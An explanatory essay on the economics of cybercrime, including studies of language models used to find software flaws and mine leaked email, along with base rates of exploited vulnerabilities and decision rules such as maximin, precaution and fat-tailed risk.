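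Signs this good are hard to find. Herley noted that even after decades of research on millions of cases, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to be positive in a woman who has breast cancer as in one who doesn't. With a sign as good as a mammogram, the criminal would attack about 65,000 people in the city and reach 94 worthwhile victims, or about one in 700.

Another of Herley's examples exaggerates the difficulty. Suppose some evidence gives a 90 percent chance that a person is a worthwhile victim when one person in 100 is. Herley wrote that the same evidence gives only a 0.09 percent chance when one person in 100,000 is. He assumed that the probability falls in proportion to d, which is roughly true of small probabilities but not of a near certainty. The exact calculation uses odds. At one in 100, the odds are 1 to 99 before the evidence and 9 to 1 after it, so the evidence multiplies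 them by 891. At one in 100,000, the odds after the evidence are

891 / 99,999 ≈ 0.0089,

which is a probability of about 0.9 percent, ten times Herley's figure. His conclusion still holds, because a criminal who needs one success in 20 can't survive on one in 113.

Criminals can improve their odds by getting victims to identify themselves. Herley used this to explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria. The story puts off nearly everyone except the few people credulous enough to send money, so the scammer wastes less time on the rest. Herley suggested that banks could make real targets harder to pick out by creating phantom accounts that look promising but contain nothing.

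Herley also suggested which attacks most people could ignore. Some require the attacker to be near the victim, for instance to read a screen over her shoulder. He guessed that perhaps one screen or keyboard in 100,000 would be worth the effort, so to find them the attacker would need a sign 5,000 times as common among those targets as among others.

### Where Herley's limit does not apply

Herley's values for d and T are illustrative rather than measured. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to observe how attackers choose their methods, and wrote that the factors behind their economic decisions remained unclear and unquantified.

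The argument doesn't apply to a single, very valuable target, such as a central bank, because the attacker already knows where to find it. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), argues that criminals who attack victims one at a time need people whose wealth is easy to see and far above average. Such people should take more precautions than the rest of us.

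It also doesn't apply to attackers who aren't after money. A jealous former husband already knows the dog's name and doesn't care whether reading his ex-wife's email is profitable. Governments steal secrets and activists deface websites for other reasons. The terrorists in Schneier's movie plots don't need to profit either, but they have few people and little money, so they still have to choose between targets.

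The limit also disappears if an attack costs almost nothing, because any gain is then enough. Herley doubted that this would happen, arguing that if attacks were free, spam would already have overwhelmed all other internet traffic. But the economics can change in other ways. He mentioned ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, as a possible source of income that worked best against people without good backups. A decade or so later, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) called it one of the most popular ways to make money from a hacked computer and noted that Bitcoin had made illicit payments easier. A company that had skimped on backups because criminals had few ways to get paid would have become an easier target for ransomware.

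### How many known flaws attackers use

If costs hold attackers back, they should leave most known vulnerabilities alone, and the records suggest that they do. By the end of 2025, the main public list of software vulnerabilities, CVE, had more than 300,000 entries. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited had about 1,500, or roughly 0.5% of the total.

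CISA lists a flaw only if it has a clear remedy and there is reliable evidence of an attack, so its count is a minimum. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw within the next 30 days. The forum cites research that found signs of exploitation for 2 to 7 percent of published vulnerabilities. Even this range probably misses some flaws that spies have used quietly against a few victims.

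These percentages are base rates, or how often something happens in a whole population. Someone who hears of a new flaw and knows nothing else about it should put the chance of exploitation at a few percent. She should raise her estimate if the software is popular and connected to the internet, and lower it if the attack requires the attacker to be physically present.

A low rate for each flaw is little comfort to a company with many of them. If a company's systems contain 100 published flaws, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being one that attackers use, the chance that they use at least one is

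1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994.

Even if the attacks all hit other companies, a manager who fixes all 100 flaws hasn't necessarily overestimated the danger of any of them, because he may have no good way to tell which five matter.

### What AI does to attackers' costs

Nicholas Carlini and his coauthors, several of whom work at AI companies, asked how large language models would change the economics of cybercrime. Criminals have usually had to choose between a crude attack on millions of people and a carefully researched attack on a few. A model that can read each victim's files and adapt the attack to them might let criminals tailor attacks to millions of people.

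Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Human attackers rarely study such programs because so few people use them. The model flagged flaws in 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them, including three of high severity. The run cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw. Companies with millions of users paid an average of $501 for reports of the same general kind of flaw. But if a flaw's value rose in proportion to the number of users, one worth $501 in a product with a million users would be worth about 50 cents in an extension with 1,000. The researchers judged that using the model to attack such extensions was very unlikely to be profitable at 2025 prices.

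They also used models to search half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A conventional tool found about 300 passwords for $1.50, and about 30 percent of its results were false alarms. A language model found more than 600, with under 5 percent false alarms, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. A more capable model worked out from one employee's messages that he was having an affair, information a blackmailer could use. Searching everyone's email with that model would have cost several thousand dollars.

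In Herley's terms, AI could lower the cost of each attack and make it easier to recognize a worthwhile victim. Suppose that a successful attack brings in $1,000 and that one person in 10,000 is a worthwhile victim. (The dollar figures are invented.)

| Cost of one attack | Success rate needed (T) | T/d |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| $0.50 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| $0.05 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |

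At 50 cents per attack, a sign as good as a mammogram would be more than enough to make attacks profitable. At 5 cents, the criminal needs no sign and can attack everyone at a profit. A lower cost would also increase the number of worthwhile victims, because someone who isn't worth a $50 attack may be worth a 5-cent one. Vauda similarly argues in *Failure got cheap* that once costs fall a thousandfold, attackers can stop choosing targets and make more attempts instead.

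The cost of an attack, C, may not fall that far, because it includes every step needed to get the money. A language model can write a convincing email for a fraction of a cent, but the thief still needs someone to move the money. Vauda also reports that one broker still offers up to $7 million for a complete method of breaking into an iPhone, so the hardest attacks have not become cheap.

Finding flaws has become easier, though. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but this was out of date within a year. In March 2026, a developer commenting on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) described the reports sent to the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. That rose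 to about ten a week, but the additional reports were worthless and AI-generated. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, and most were correct. For the first time, the developer was also seeing different people report the same flaw.

This is one developer's account, and it concerns flaws that people reported, not attacks. It may even be good news, because he suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing new ones, which would eventually clear the backlog. Other readers of LWN expected large projects to run the same tools on their own code before criminals did. They were less hopeful about small projects, whose developers may not have time to do so. Similarly, when Carlini's team reported the flaws it had found to the developers of the extensions, only one replied.

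A surge in reported flaws could also make the base rate misleading. If AI doubles the number of published flaws and attackers exploit 50% more flaws than before, the share exploited will fall by a quarter even though the number of dangerous flaws rises.

### Why precautions accumulate

Security advice tends to grow longer, and Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gave a logical reason. Suppose an expert says that a twelve-character password is *enough* to keep an account safe. One break-in at an account with such a password proves her wrong. If she says instead that a twelve-character password is *necessary*, we can refute her only by finding an account that is safe with a shorter one. But we can never observe that an account is safe, only that nobody has broken into it yet. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble,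 but this doesn't prove the account is safe, because someone might guess the password tomorrow.

A new attack can justify adding a precaution, but in Herley's words "no possible observation argues one out". Schneier had complained that worst-case thinkers demand proof that a disaster is impossible. Herley showed that anyone who disputes common advice of the form "you must do this to be secure" would need the same impossible proof.

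The milder claim that a precaution makes people safer is hard to refute for other reasons. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. Many attacks are also too rare for a fair test. If one user in a million falls victim each year and a precaution halves the risk, a year-long trial with ten million users in each group would produce about ten victims without the precaution and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

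Mathematical proof doesn't solve the problem. Herley and van Oorschot stressed in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a proof only brings out what its assumptions already contain. To prove that a precaution is necessary, one has to assume what attackers can do, and no observation can show that they can't do it.

A list of precautions may become impossible to follow if nobody can remove anything from it. Experts advise a different strong password for every account. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random binary digits, even if the passwords were only moderately strong. This is about as hard as memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi.

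The recent history of password rules is a good test of Herley's argument. Many organizations follow the guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and for years they made people change their passwords every 90 days and include capitals, digits and symbols. In 2017, a year after Herley's paper, NIST advised against both practices. The final version of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) is firmer about required characters, changing "should not" to "shall not", according to Rolling Thunder Security.

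So institutions can drop a precaution, despite what Herley's phrase suggests. NIST didn't need to find an account that was certain to be safe without the old rules. The rules were supposed to make passwords harder to guess, but people tend to choose weak, predictable passwords when they have to change them often. Researchers can test this claim because it is about how people behave. Herley's logic allows for such cases, because he says a claim becomes testable once its author specifies when the precaution should make a visible difference.

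In other respects the history supports him. He told the IEEE interviewer that people had been wrong about passwords for decades because they had no way to learn of their mistake. The 2025 guidelines banned one set of rules but raised the minimum length from 8 characters to 15 for a password that is an account's only protection. If 12 characters would have worked just as well, it may take a long time for anyone to find out.

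Herley advised managers to ask themselves what evidence would convince them that a policy is wrong. If they can't think of any, something is wrong with the policy, or at least with their reasons for it.

### The demand for a working demonstration

Security researchers discourage far-fetched warnings by asking for a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can exploit the alleged flaw. The crude slogan for this is "POC or GTFO", meaning "proof of concept or get out". *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why the field needs this practice.

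People remember correct warnings and forget mistaken ones, which rewards researchers for issuing many. Suppose a researcher warns of 40 independent attacks, each with a 5 percent chance of happening within three years. On average two will happen, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent. She can point to the warnings that came true, and few people will remember the rest. Someone who had called all 40 attacks unlikely would have been right to do so, but would get little credit for it and some blame for any that happened.

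The essay describes other pressures in the same direction. Alarming predictions make security researchers more valuable to employers and give journalists a story. People who enter the field already tend to think insecurity is a serious problem. Newcomers also underestimate defenders. They keep devising attacks that almost work, and they blame bad luck when an engineer had anticipated the attack. The essay compares them to chess players who "see ghosts", or defend against threats that aren't on the board.

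These are reasons to expect security professionals to exaggerate in public even if imagining attacks doesn't change what they privately believe. But the essay has no data on how often warnings turn out to be wrong, and companies that would have to pay for repairs have an incentive to understate the risks.

A demonstration can also improve the defense. In the essay's imaginary example, a partygoer in the 1980s warns the programmer who wrote fingerd, a network program, that someone could send it an oversized message and take control of the computer. They agree on a defense, but the attack it is meant to stop would never have worked. In a second version, the programmer demands a proof of concept. The partygoer spends eight weeks on one, discovers that his original idea was mistaken, and returns with an attack that works, so they can design a defense against a real threat. According to the essay,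 even this wouldn't have saved them, because a cleverer attacker would soon have found a way around the new defense.

A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible, but not that anyone will use it. The essay's example of an overrated threat is Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby parts of it. Yet Google researchers published working Rowhammer attacks in 2015, so it had already passed the proof-of-concept test. Carlini's team demonstrated several attacks that they thought were too expensive to be worthwhile. To judge whether criminals will adopt an attack, we still have to ask Herley's questions about cost and gain.

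The norm also causes people to dismiss some real threats. A flaw may be real even if the person who suspects it lacks the skill or the eight weeks to prove it, and criminals who have a working attack don't publish it. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 100 warnings, of which 10 are correct, and researchers can demonstrate 7 of those 10. If the company acts only on demonstrations, it ignores 90 false alarms and 3 real flaws. If each response costs $10,000, the policy saves $930,000, which is worthwhile unless the missed flaws cost more than $310,000 each on average. The policy is probably a good one for flaws that could leak a mailing list, but probably not for flaws that could shut down a hospital.

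AI is also changing this calculation. In 2025, Carlini's team asked their model to write proofs of concept for the flaws it had found, and it couldn't. The blog post that LWN discussed in 2026 predicted a steady supply of serious flaws, each with a reliable working attack. If that happens, fewer real flaws will lack a demonstration, but asking for one will no longer keep maintainers' workload down. The Linux kernel's security team has already had to recruit more people.

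Some dangers are too serious to demonstrate. One reader of the LessWrong essay said he wouldn't want to see a proof of concept for a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. For such cases, he suggested a gentler version of the slogan, that people should either demonstrate the danger or admit they are unsure.

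## When the worst case is the right basis for a decision

People who admit they don't know how likely a disaster is still have to decide what to do about it. Decision theorists have developed several rules for such choices, and under some of them, people plan for the worst without expecting it. This can be a good approach in certain circumstances, but people still have to judge which disasters are likely enough to consider.

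### Four rules for one field

Suppose a farmer with one field can plant maize, which does very well with good rain, or sorghum, which survives a drought. The table gives the utility of each result, a number for how good it would be for her. Utility already allows for the fact that losing a dollar hurts more when she has few left. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Crop | Good rain | Poor rain | Drought |
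|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Sorghum | 60 | 55 | 40 |

Four decision rules give her conflicting advice.

| Rule | What she compares | Maize | Sorghum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average result | 64 | 54.5 | Maize |
| Maximin | Worst result | 10 | 40 | Sorghum |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret (lower is better) | 30 | 40 | Maize |
| Maxmin expected utility | Lowest average over several forecasts | 46 | 50.5 | Sorghum |

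To maximize expected utility, she has to know a probability for each kind of weather, or at least be willing to state one. Suppose she trusts a forecast that gives good rain a 50 percent chance, poor rain 30 percent and drought 20 percent. The expected utilities are

The expected values are 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 64 for maize and 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.2 × 40 = 54.5 for sorghum.

If she uses maximin, she looks only at the worst result for each crop and plants sorghum. She would make the same choice even if a drought came only once in a thousand years. She needs no probabilities, but she does need a complete list of what could happen.

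The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The farmer's regret is the gap between what she gets and what the best crop for that weather would have given her. If she plants maize and there is a drought, her regret is 30. If she plants sorghum and it rains well, her regret is 40, so she plants maize. This rule needs no probabilities either, but her decision can change when she learns of a crop she would never choose. Suppose a neighbor mentions prickly pear, which would give her 75 in a drought and nothing otherwise. She won't plant it, because her regret after good rain would be 100. But with prickly pear available, her regret over maize in a drought rises from 30 to 65, while her largest regret over sorghum is still 40, so she should now plant sorghum.

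Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed a rule for people who have some idea of the probabilities but can't settle on one set of them. Suppose the farmer has a second forecast, which gives good rain 30 percent, poor rain 30 percent and drought 40 percent, and she can't tell which forecast is better. Under the second forecast, maize has an expected utility of 46 and sorghum 50.5. She takes the lower of the two forecasts' figures for each crop, then plants the crop whose lower figure is higher, which is sorghum. If the second forecast had put drought at 30 percent and good rain at 40, she would have planted maize, so her choice depends on how pessimistic a forecast she is willing to consider. The rule would be the same as expected utility if she trusted only one forecast, and the same as maximin if she allowed every possible set of probabilities.

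### Caution without a false belief

Gilboa and Schmeidler started from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colors. A person wins $100 by correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which color they bet on but would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn explains this, because if they thought it was less than one half, they should be eager to bet on red.

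Suppose a person thinks the share of black balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 30 to 70 percent, and the rest are red. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, she values a bet on either color as if it had a 30 percent chance of winning. She can't believe that both chances are 30 percent, because they must add up to 100. The low figure reflects how she values bets under uncertainty and doesn't show that she is pessimistic about the urn.

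Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices meet a short list of conditions acts as though following this rule. One condition is that a mixture of two equally good bets is never worse than either bet alone. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on has exactly a one-half chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. The proof doesn't establish which set of probabilities a person should consider. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper on the same model, calls a choice "objectively rational" only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. Neither crop meets that test for the farmer, since maize is better under one forecast and sorghum under the other.

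A farmer might also plant sorghum while fully accepting the more cheerful forecast. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argued that people can reasonably give extra weight to an option's worse results without changing the probabilities. In her method, we start from an option's worst result and add each improvement on it, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of that chance. Under the first forecast, the farmer has an 80 percent chance of at least poor rain and a 50 percent chance of good rain, so the values are

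10 + 0.8² × 30 + 0.5² × 60 = 44.2 for maize and
40 + 0.8² × 15 + 0.5² × 5 = 50.85 for sorghum.

Buchak thinks such caution matters most for one-off choices. Someone who takes the same gamble many times can be fairly sure of getting close to the average, so cautious and bold people will usually make the same choice.

Buchak says in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* that a worst-case argument can rest on two separate attitudes. People may decide pessimistically because they can't assign precise probabilities, or they may give more weight to bad outcomes even when they can. A farmer with either attitude might plant sorghum in case of drought and still predict the weather as well as her neighbors do.

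### Rawls, Harsanyi and a flight to Chicago

The most famous use of maximin is in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He thought they would use maximin and choose the rules that made the worst position as good as possible.

The economist John Harsanyi accepted this way of thinking about justice and said he had used it before Rawls did, but he thought Rawls's decision rule, maximin, was absurd. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) gives the example of someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that requires a flight to get there. The worst result of staying is a dull job, while the worst result of going is death in a plane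 crash, so anyone who follows maximin turns down Chicago however safe flying is. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi thought Rawls's people should instead assume they have an equal chance of being anyone and maximize expected utility, which leads them to choose the society with the highest average utility.

Harsanyi had to assume that the person who stays in New York has no chance of dying in the near future. Without that assumption, death is the worst result of both jobs, and maximin gives no reason to choose one over the other. So besides being timid, maximin can give recommendations that depend on whether someone has listed a risk such as a gas explosion in New York.

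Rawls never recommended maximin for everyday choices. He said it was suitable only when three conditions hold:

1. The chooser has no reliable way of estimating the probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gaining anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The choice between jobs meets only the third condition. Airlines have crash records, so the risk of a crash can be estimated, and most people care a great deal about the difference between a dull career and a good one. Harsanyi's example is therefore a strong objection to maximin as a general rule, but a weak one to the limited use Rawls proposed. Rawls's own case may not meet all three conditions either, because people who don't know their place in society might care very much about living better than the minimum.

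### Gardiner's principle and its fourth condition

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy. Critics had complained that the precautionary principle was either too weak to matter or so strong that it was absurd. Gardiner proposed that people should use maximin when the probabilities are unknown or unreliable, they have little to gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could have unacceptable results. He thought climate change might qualify. He also added a fourth condition, that people should count only realistic threats.

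*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argued that this principle does not capture what people have in mind in central cases of precaution, and suggested that a few practices from navigation capture it better. The objection is mainly about whether one principle can cover every kind of caution, so Gardiner's conditions could still be the right ones for using maximin.

The condition about realism is harder to defend as part of a rule meant to work without probabilities. Suppose the farmer learns about flocks of birds that strip sorghum but leave maize alone because of its husks. In a season with good rain and a flock, sorghum gives her 0 and maize 100. If she adds this column to her table, the worst result for sorghum is 0 and the worst for maize is still 10, so maximin now favors maize. A one in 10,000 chance of a flock would lower the expected utility of sorghum by less than 0.01, but including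 it in the table reverses her decision under maximin.

She can keep planting sorghum under Gardiner's principle only by claiming that the birds aren't a realistic threat. She may be able to show that they can't live in her region. If they can, her only remaining reason is that the threat is too unlikely, which is a judgment of probability.

This judgment can be rough, because she only has to decide whether the birds are likely enough to count, which is easier than choosing between one in 1,000 and one in 3,000. But even a rough judgment is open to the distortions that psychologists have found in estimates. If vivid stories about flocks make them seem more likely, she will put them in the table, where maximin gives them as much influence as a drought. So Schneier's complaint about belief also applies to this rule, when people decide what to consider.

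Whether a threat meets the cutoff also depends on how people describe it. Suppose a city ignores any attack with a yearly probability below one in 1,000, and the yearly chance of some attack on a crowded place is one in 100. Planners who consider all such attacks together will prepare. If they instead list 20 equally likely plots, each has a probability of one in 2,000, and they will ignore them all. Henry Shue, another philosopher who has written on climate change, calls the demand for realism an "anti-paranoia requirement", but applying it to a list of specific plots can make people complacent.

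### Precautions have worst cases too

Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle because precautions can also do harm. *The Paralyzing Principle*, his article for the Cato Institute, mentions estimates that global warming could cost more than $5 trillion a year by 2100 and cause many deaths from malaria. But cutting emissions as the Kyoto Protocol required would also impose large costs, which could harm people's health by making them poorer. Similarly, a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident will probably burn more fossil fuel, which is also dangerous. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both using nuclear power and giving it up. *Precautions & nature*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, calls the strongest forms of the principle incoherent for this reason.

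The philosopher Neil Manson made the point more abstractly in 2002. He considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, justifies stopping it. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The usual reply to Pascal is that some other god might punish people for believing on those grounds. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, and if mere possibility is enough, this counts as much against the precaution as the original possibility counts against the activity.

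Schneier noticed the same flaw in arguments about power plants. Maximin usually avoids this flaw, but if every option could lead to human extinction, their worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin can't be used to choose between them.

### Three replies to the symmetry problem

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson didn't think the problem justified ignoring possibilities altogether. His *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) discussed nanotechnology, where predictions ranged from cheap solar power to self-replicating machines that replace humanity. Nobody knew whether most of these devices could exist, so nobody could estimate their probabilities. Hansson studied what he called mere possibility arguments, in which someone concludes that people should or shouldn't do something only because it could have a certain result.

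Some of these arguments are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun. Nobody has any reason to think the pistol is loaded, but the possibility that it might be is enough reason not to pull the trigger, because he loses nothing by putting it down. Hansson contrasted this with the suggestion that scientists should stop work on tiny devices for carrying drugs through the body, because the devices might turn out to be toxic after many years. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, and that benefit would be lost if the work stopped.

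Hansson proposed two tests for whether a feared result is a reason to avoid an action. The first is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For example, some people feared that armies would attack with insect-sized flying robots, but governments might equally use such robots to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely. The second is to ask whether the feared result could happen just as easily without the action. Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but almost any useful new technology might do that, so it isn't a special reason to stop nanotechnology.

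The tests make it harder for people to mention only the possibilities that suit them, because they must also look for others. The tests still require some judgment of likelihood, since Hansson asks whether the alternative is "not less plausible". He explained that this includes cases where people can't tell which of two results is more plausible. If so, a critic can defeat a serious warning with a far-fetched alternative whenever nobody knows enough to rank the two. Hansson later put the tests into a longer procedure in which scientists first try to refute or sharpen each possibility, which should make this less likely.

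Gregor Betz, a philosopher who has written about climate scenarios, distinguished two standards for deciding which possibilities to count. Under the stricter one, scientists count a scenario as possible only after they have shown that it fits what they know, for example by producing it in a climate model. Under the looser one, they invent scenarios freely and count each one as possible until someone shows that it conflicts with what they know. Betz preferred the looser standard because models leave things out, and a planner who relies on them will miss surprises such as the hole in the ozone layer.

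His reasoning fits the finding that car mechanics gave too little weight to causes missing from a diagram. But the looser standard allows every movie-plot scenario that nobody has refuted, and refuting a scenario usually takes more work than inventing one. The standard may suit climate scientists better than people who worry about terrorists, because climate scientists can test scenarios against physical laws and a long record of past climates.

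Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution should be proportional to the danger. He meant, first, that people must hold the precaution to the same standard as the danger. If a bare possibility of disaster is enough to ban nuclear power, a bare possibility that the ban will cause disaster is enough to forbid the ban. To escape this deadlock, people have to require better evidence of harm, such as a known mechanism, until the standard rules out the original danger but not some precaution against it. Second, if several precautions meet the standard, they should choose one with fewer harmful side effects.

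Steel answers Sunstein most clearly, because he explains what to do when a standard forbids everything. But he also concedes a good deal. People have to raise the standard until the dangers on one side have better evidence than those on the other, so a rule about worst cases becomes partly a rule about evidence. Buchak concedes even more, because her rule gives some weight to every outcome, good or bad, and so counts the costs of precautions directly. She thinks people choosing a climate policy should assume future generations are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, since nobody can ask them. That can justify expensive cuts in emissions to avoid a fairly small chance of disaster, but not unlimited spending on them.

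Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no decision rule can be precautionary and also meet other basic requirements of rational choice. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Boyer-Kassem rejected several of Peterson's premises, including his way of representing uncertainty.

### Weitzman's fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman tried to justify great caution about climate change using expected utility rather than maximin. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he found that in some cases the worst outcomes still dominate the calculation.

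His argument depends on the tails of a probability distribution, the parts that cover extreme results. The bell-shaped normal distribution has thin tails. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that a result more than three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average occurs 0.13 percent of the time. A result more than six above it occurs about one time in a billion. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly as results get more extreme. One example is a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped. With the same standard deviation, it gives results more than three standard deviations above the average 0.7 percent of the time, and results more than six above it about one time in 1,050.

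Weitzman pointed out that people have to estimate the spread of a distribution from a limited number of observations. Even if the climate's effect on the economy followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who allowed for this uncertainty would have to use a Student-t distribution. More observations make its tails thinner, but no finite number makes them as thin as a normal distribution's. Disasters are rare, so people can learn little about them from data on ordinary years.

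He then asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. The answer is

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy.

Here y is the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set to 1, and f(y) is the probability density of y. β accounts for people's impatience, and η measures how much more an extra unit of consumption is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. The integral adds up the value of the extra unit in every possible future, weighted by how likely that future is.

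Weitzman suggested that η is about 2. An extra unit of consumption is then worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth, and a million times as much if it falls to a thousandth. On a logarithmic scale, these falls are one, two and three equal steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability density falls with the sixth power of the number of steps. Two steps are then 1/64 as probable as one, and three steps are 1/729 as probable. If we count the probability of one step as 1, the contributions to the integral are 100, then 10,000 / 64 ≈ 156, then 1,000,000 / 729 ≈ 1,372. The contributions keep growing, so the total is infinite. With a normal distribution, the probabilities eventually fall fast enough to keep the total finite.

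Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. He knew people can't pay an infinite price, so he made the answer finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum, beyond which civilization would effectively be dead. But the answer then depends heavily on that minimum, and nobody knows whether to put it at a hundredth or a thousandth of today's level. Weitzman (2011) later said he cared much more about these basic ideas than about the theorem.

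In Weitzman's model, ignorance is a reason to act, though Schneier criticized worst-case thinkers for treating it as one. This doesn't depend on exaggerating any risk, because a person who doesn't know how spread out the possible outcomes are should give extreme outcomes a higher probability than someone who does know.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic study of climate change, thought the theorem led to implausible conclusions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that might strike the Earth and that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay that sum even when the chance of a strike is 1 in 10^1,000,000. People don't behave like this, and it is hard to see why they should. Nordhaus thought we should treat the end of all consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely so.

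He also objected that fat tails alone do not produce the result, which depends on how fat they are and how strongly people dislike risk. When he looked at past collapses in consumption, the tails did not seem fat enough, and evidence from the ancient climate suggested an upper limit on warming. The theorem also leaves out policies. If no policy could stop the very largest asteroids, the damage they would do has no bearing on how much to spend on stopping smaller ones.

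Nordhaus suggested testing how a decision changes as planners consider rarer events. Suppose they ignore earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years and decide to ban building within 100 meters of a fault. They then include earthquakes that come once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the best distance soon stops changing, rare earthquakes matter but planners can still make a sensible decision. If it keeps rising, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Nordhaus found no convincing evidence that climate change was such a case, and in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) he concluded that there is no universal rule for when to trust the analysis.

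The asteroid is a good objection to an infinite result, but Weitzman had already given up that result. The objection doesn't refute his weaker claim, that the answer may depend on a minimum nobody can estimate. How much that claim matters for climate change depends on the evidence, some of which has changed. Weitzman estimated from 22 studies that there was about a 5 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the top of its "very likely" range for that warming at 5°C.

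### When to adopt a worst-case standard

Someone can plan for the worst case and still have accurate beliefs, as the locksmith did when she built for expert burglars. Five circumstances can make such caution reasonable. They usually do so in combination, and each has exceptions.

An opponent who searches for weaknesses can make the worst case likely. If a spiteful god chose the weather after seeing what the farmer had planted, the farmer would get 10 from maize and 40 from sorghum, so planting sorghum would also maximize her expected utility. This reason for planning around the worst case fails if nobody is searching, or if searching takes more effort than the gain is worth to an attacker. It is also weak when an attacker who finds one door locked will try the neighbor's, because the lock only moves the harm somewhere else.

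Irreversible losses deserve extra caution because nobody can learn from them or make up for them later. A bet that doubles a person's wealth nine times out of ten and otherwise takes everything has an excellent average return, but someone who takes it 20 times in a row has only a 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, chance of having any money left. Irreversibility alone doesn't justify deciding by the worst case, as Harsanyi's traveler shows, since every flight carries some risk of death. It also stops favoring a precaution that causes irreversible losses itself, as when a patient dies while regulators wait for more evidence about a drug that could have helped.

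When people have no usable probabilities, they can't calculate an expected utility, and a rule that requires less information may be the best they can do. But they should first check how much information the decision requires. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above a break-even point of one in 50,000, and all the serious estimates lie between one in 1,000 and one in ten. People can then take the precaution without choosing among the estimates or assuming the worst. If every serious estimate were far below the break-even point, they could decide against the precaution just as easily. A lack of probabilities is a reason to use a worst-case standard only when the break-even point falls inside the range of estimates. Even then it is a weak reason if people stand to lose a lot by being cautious, because Rawls's second condition isn't met.

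Protection may also be so easy that the probability of catastrophe hardly matters. Putting down the pistol takes no effort, so the break-even probability is practically zero. This reasoning can go wrong when nobody counts the full burden. Each of 60 daily safety checks may look justified alone because it takes only a minute, but together they take an hour. The burden may also fall on someone other than the person who orders the precaution, as when a company makes its customers memorize longer passwords.

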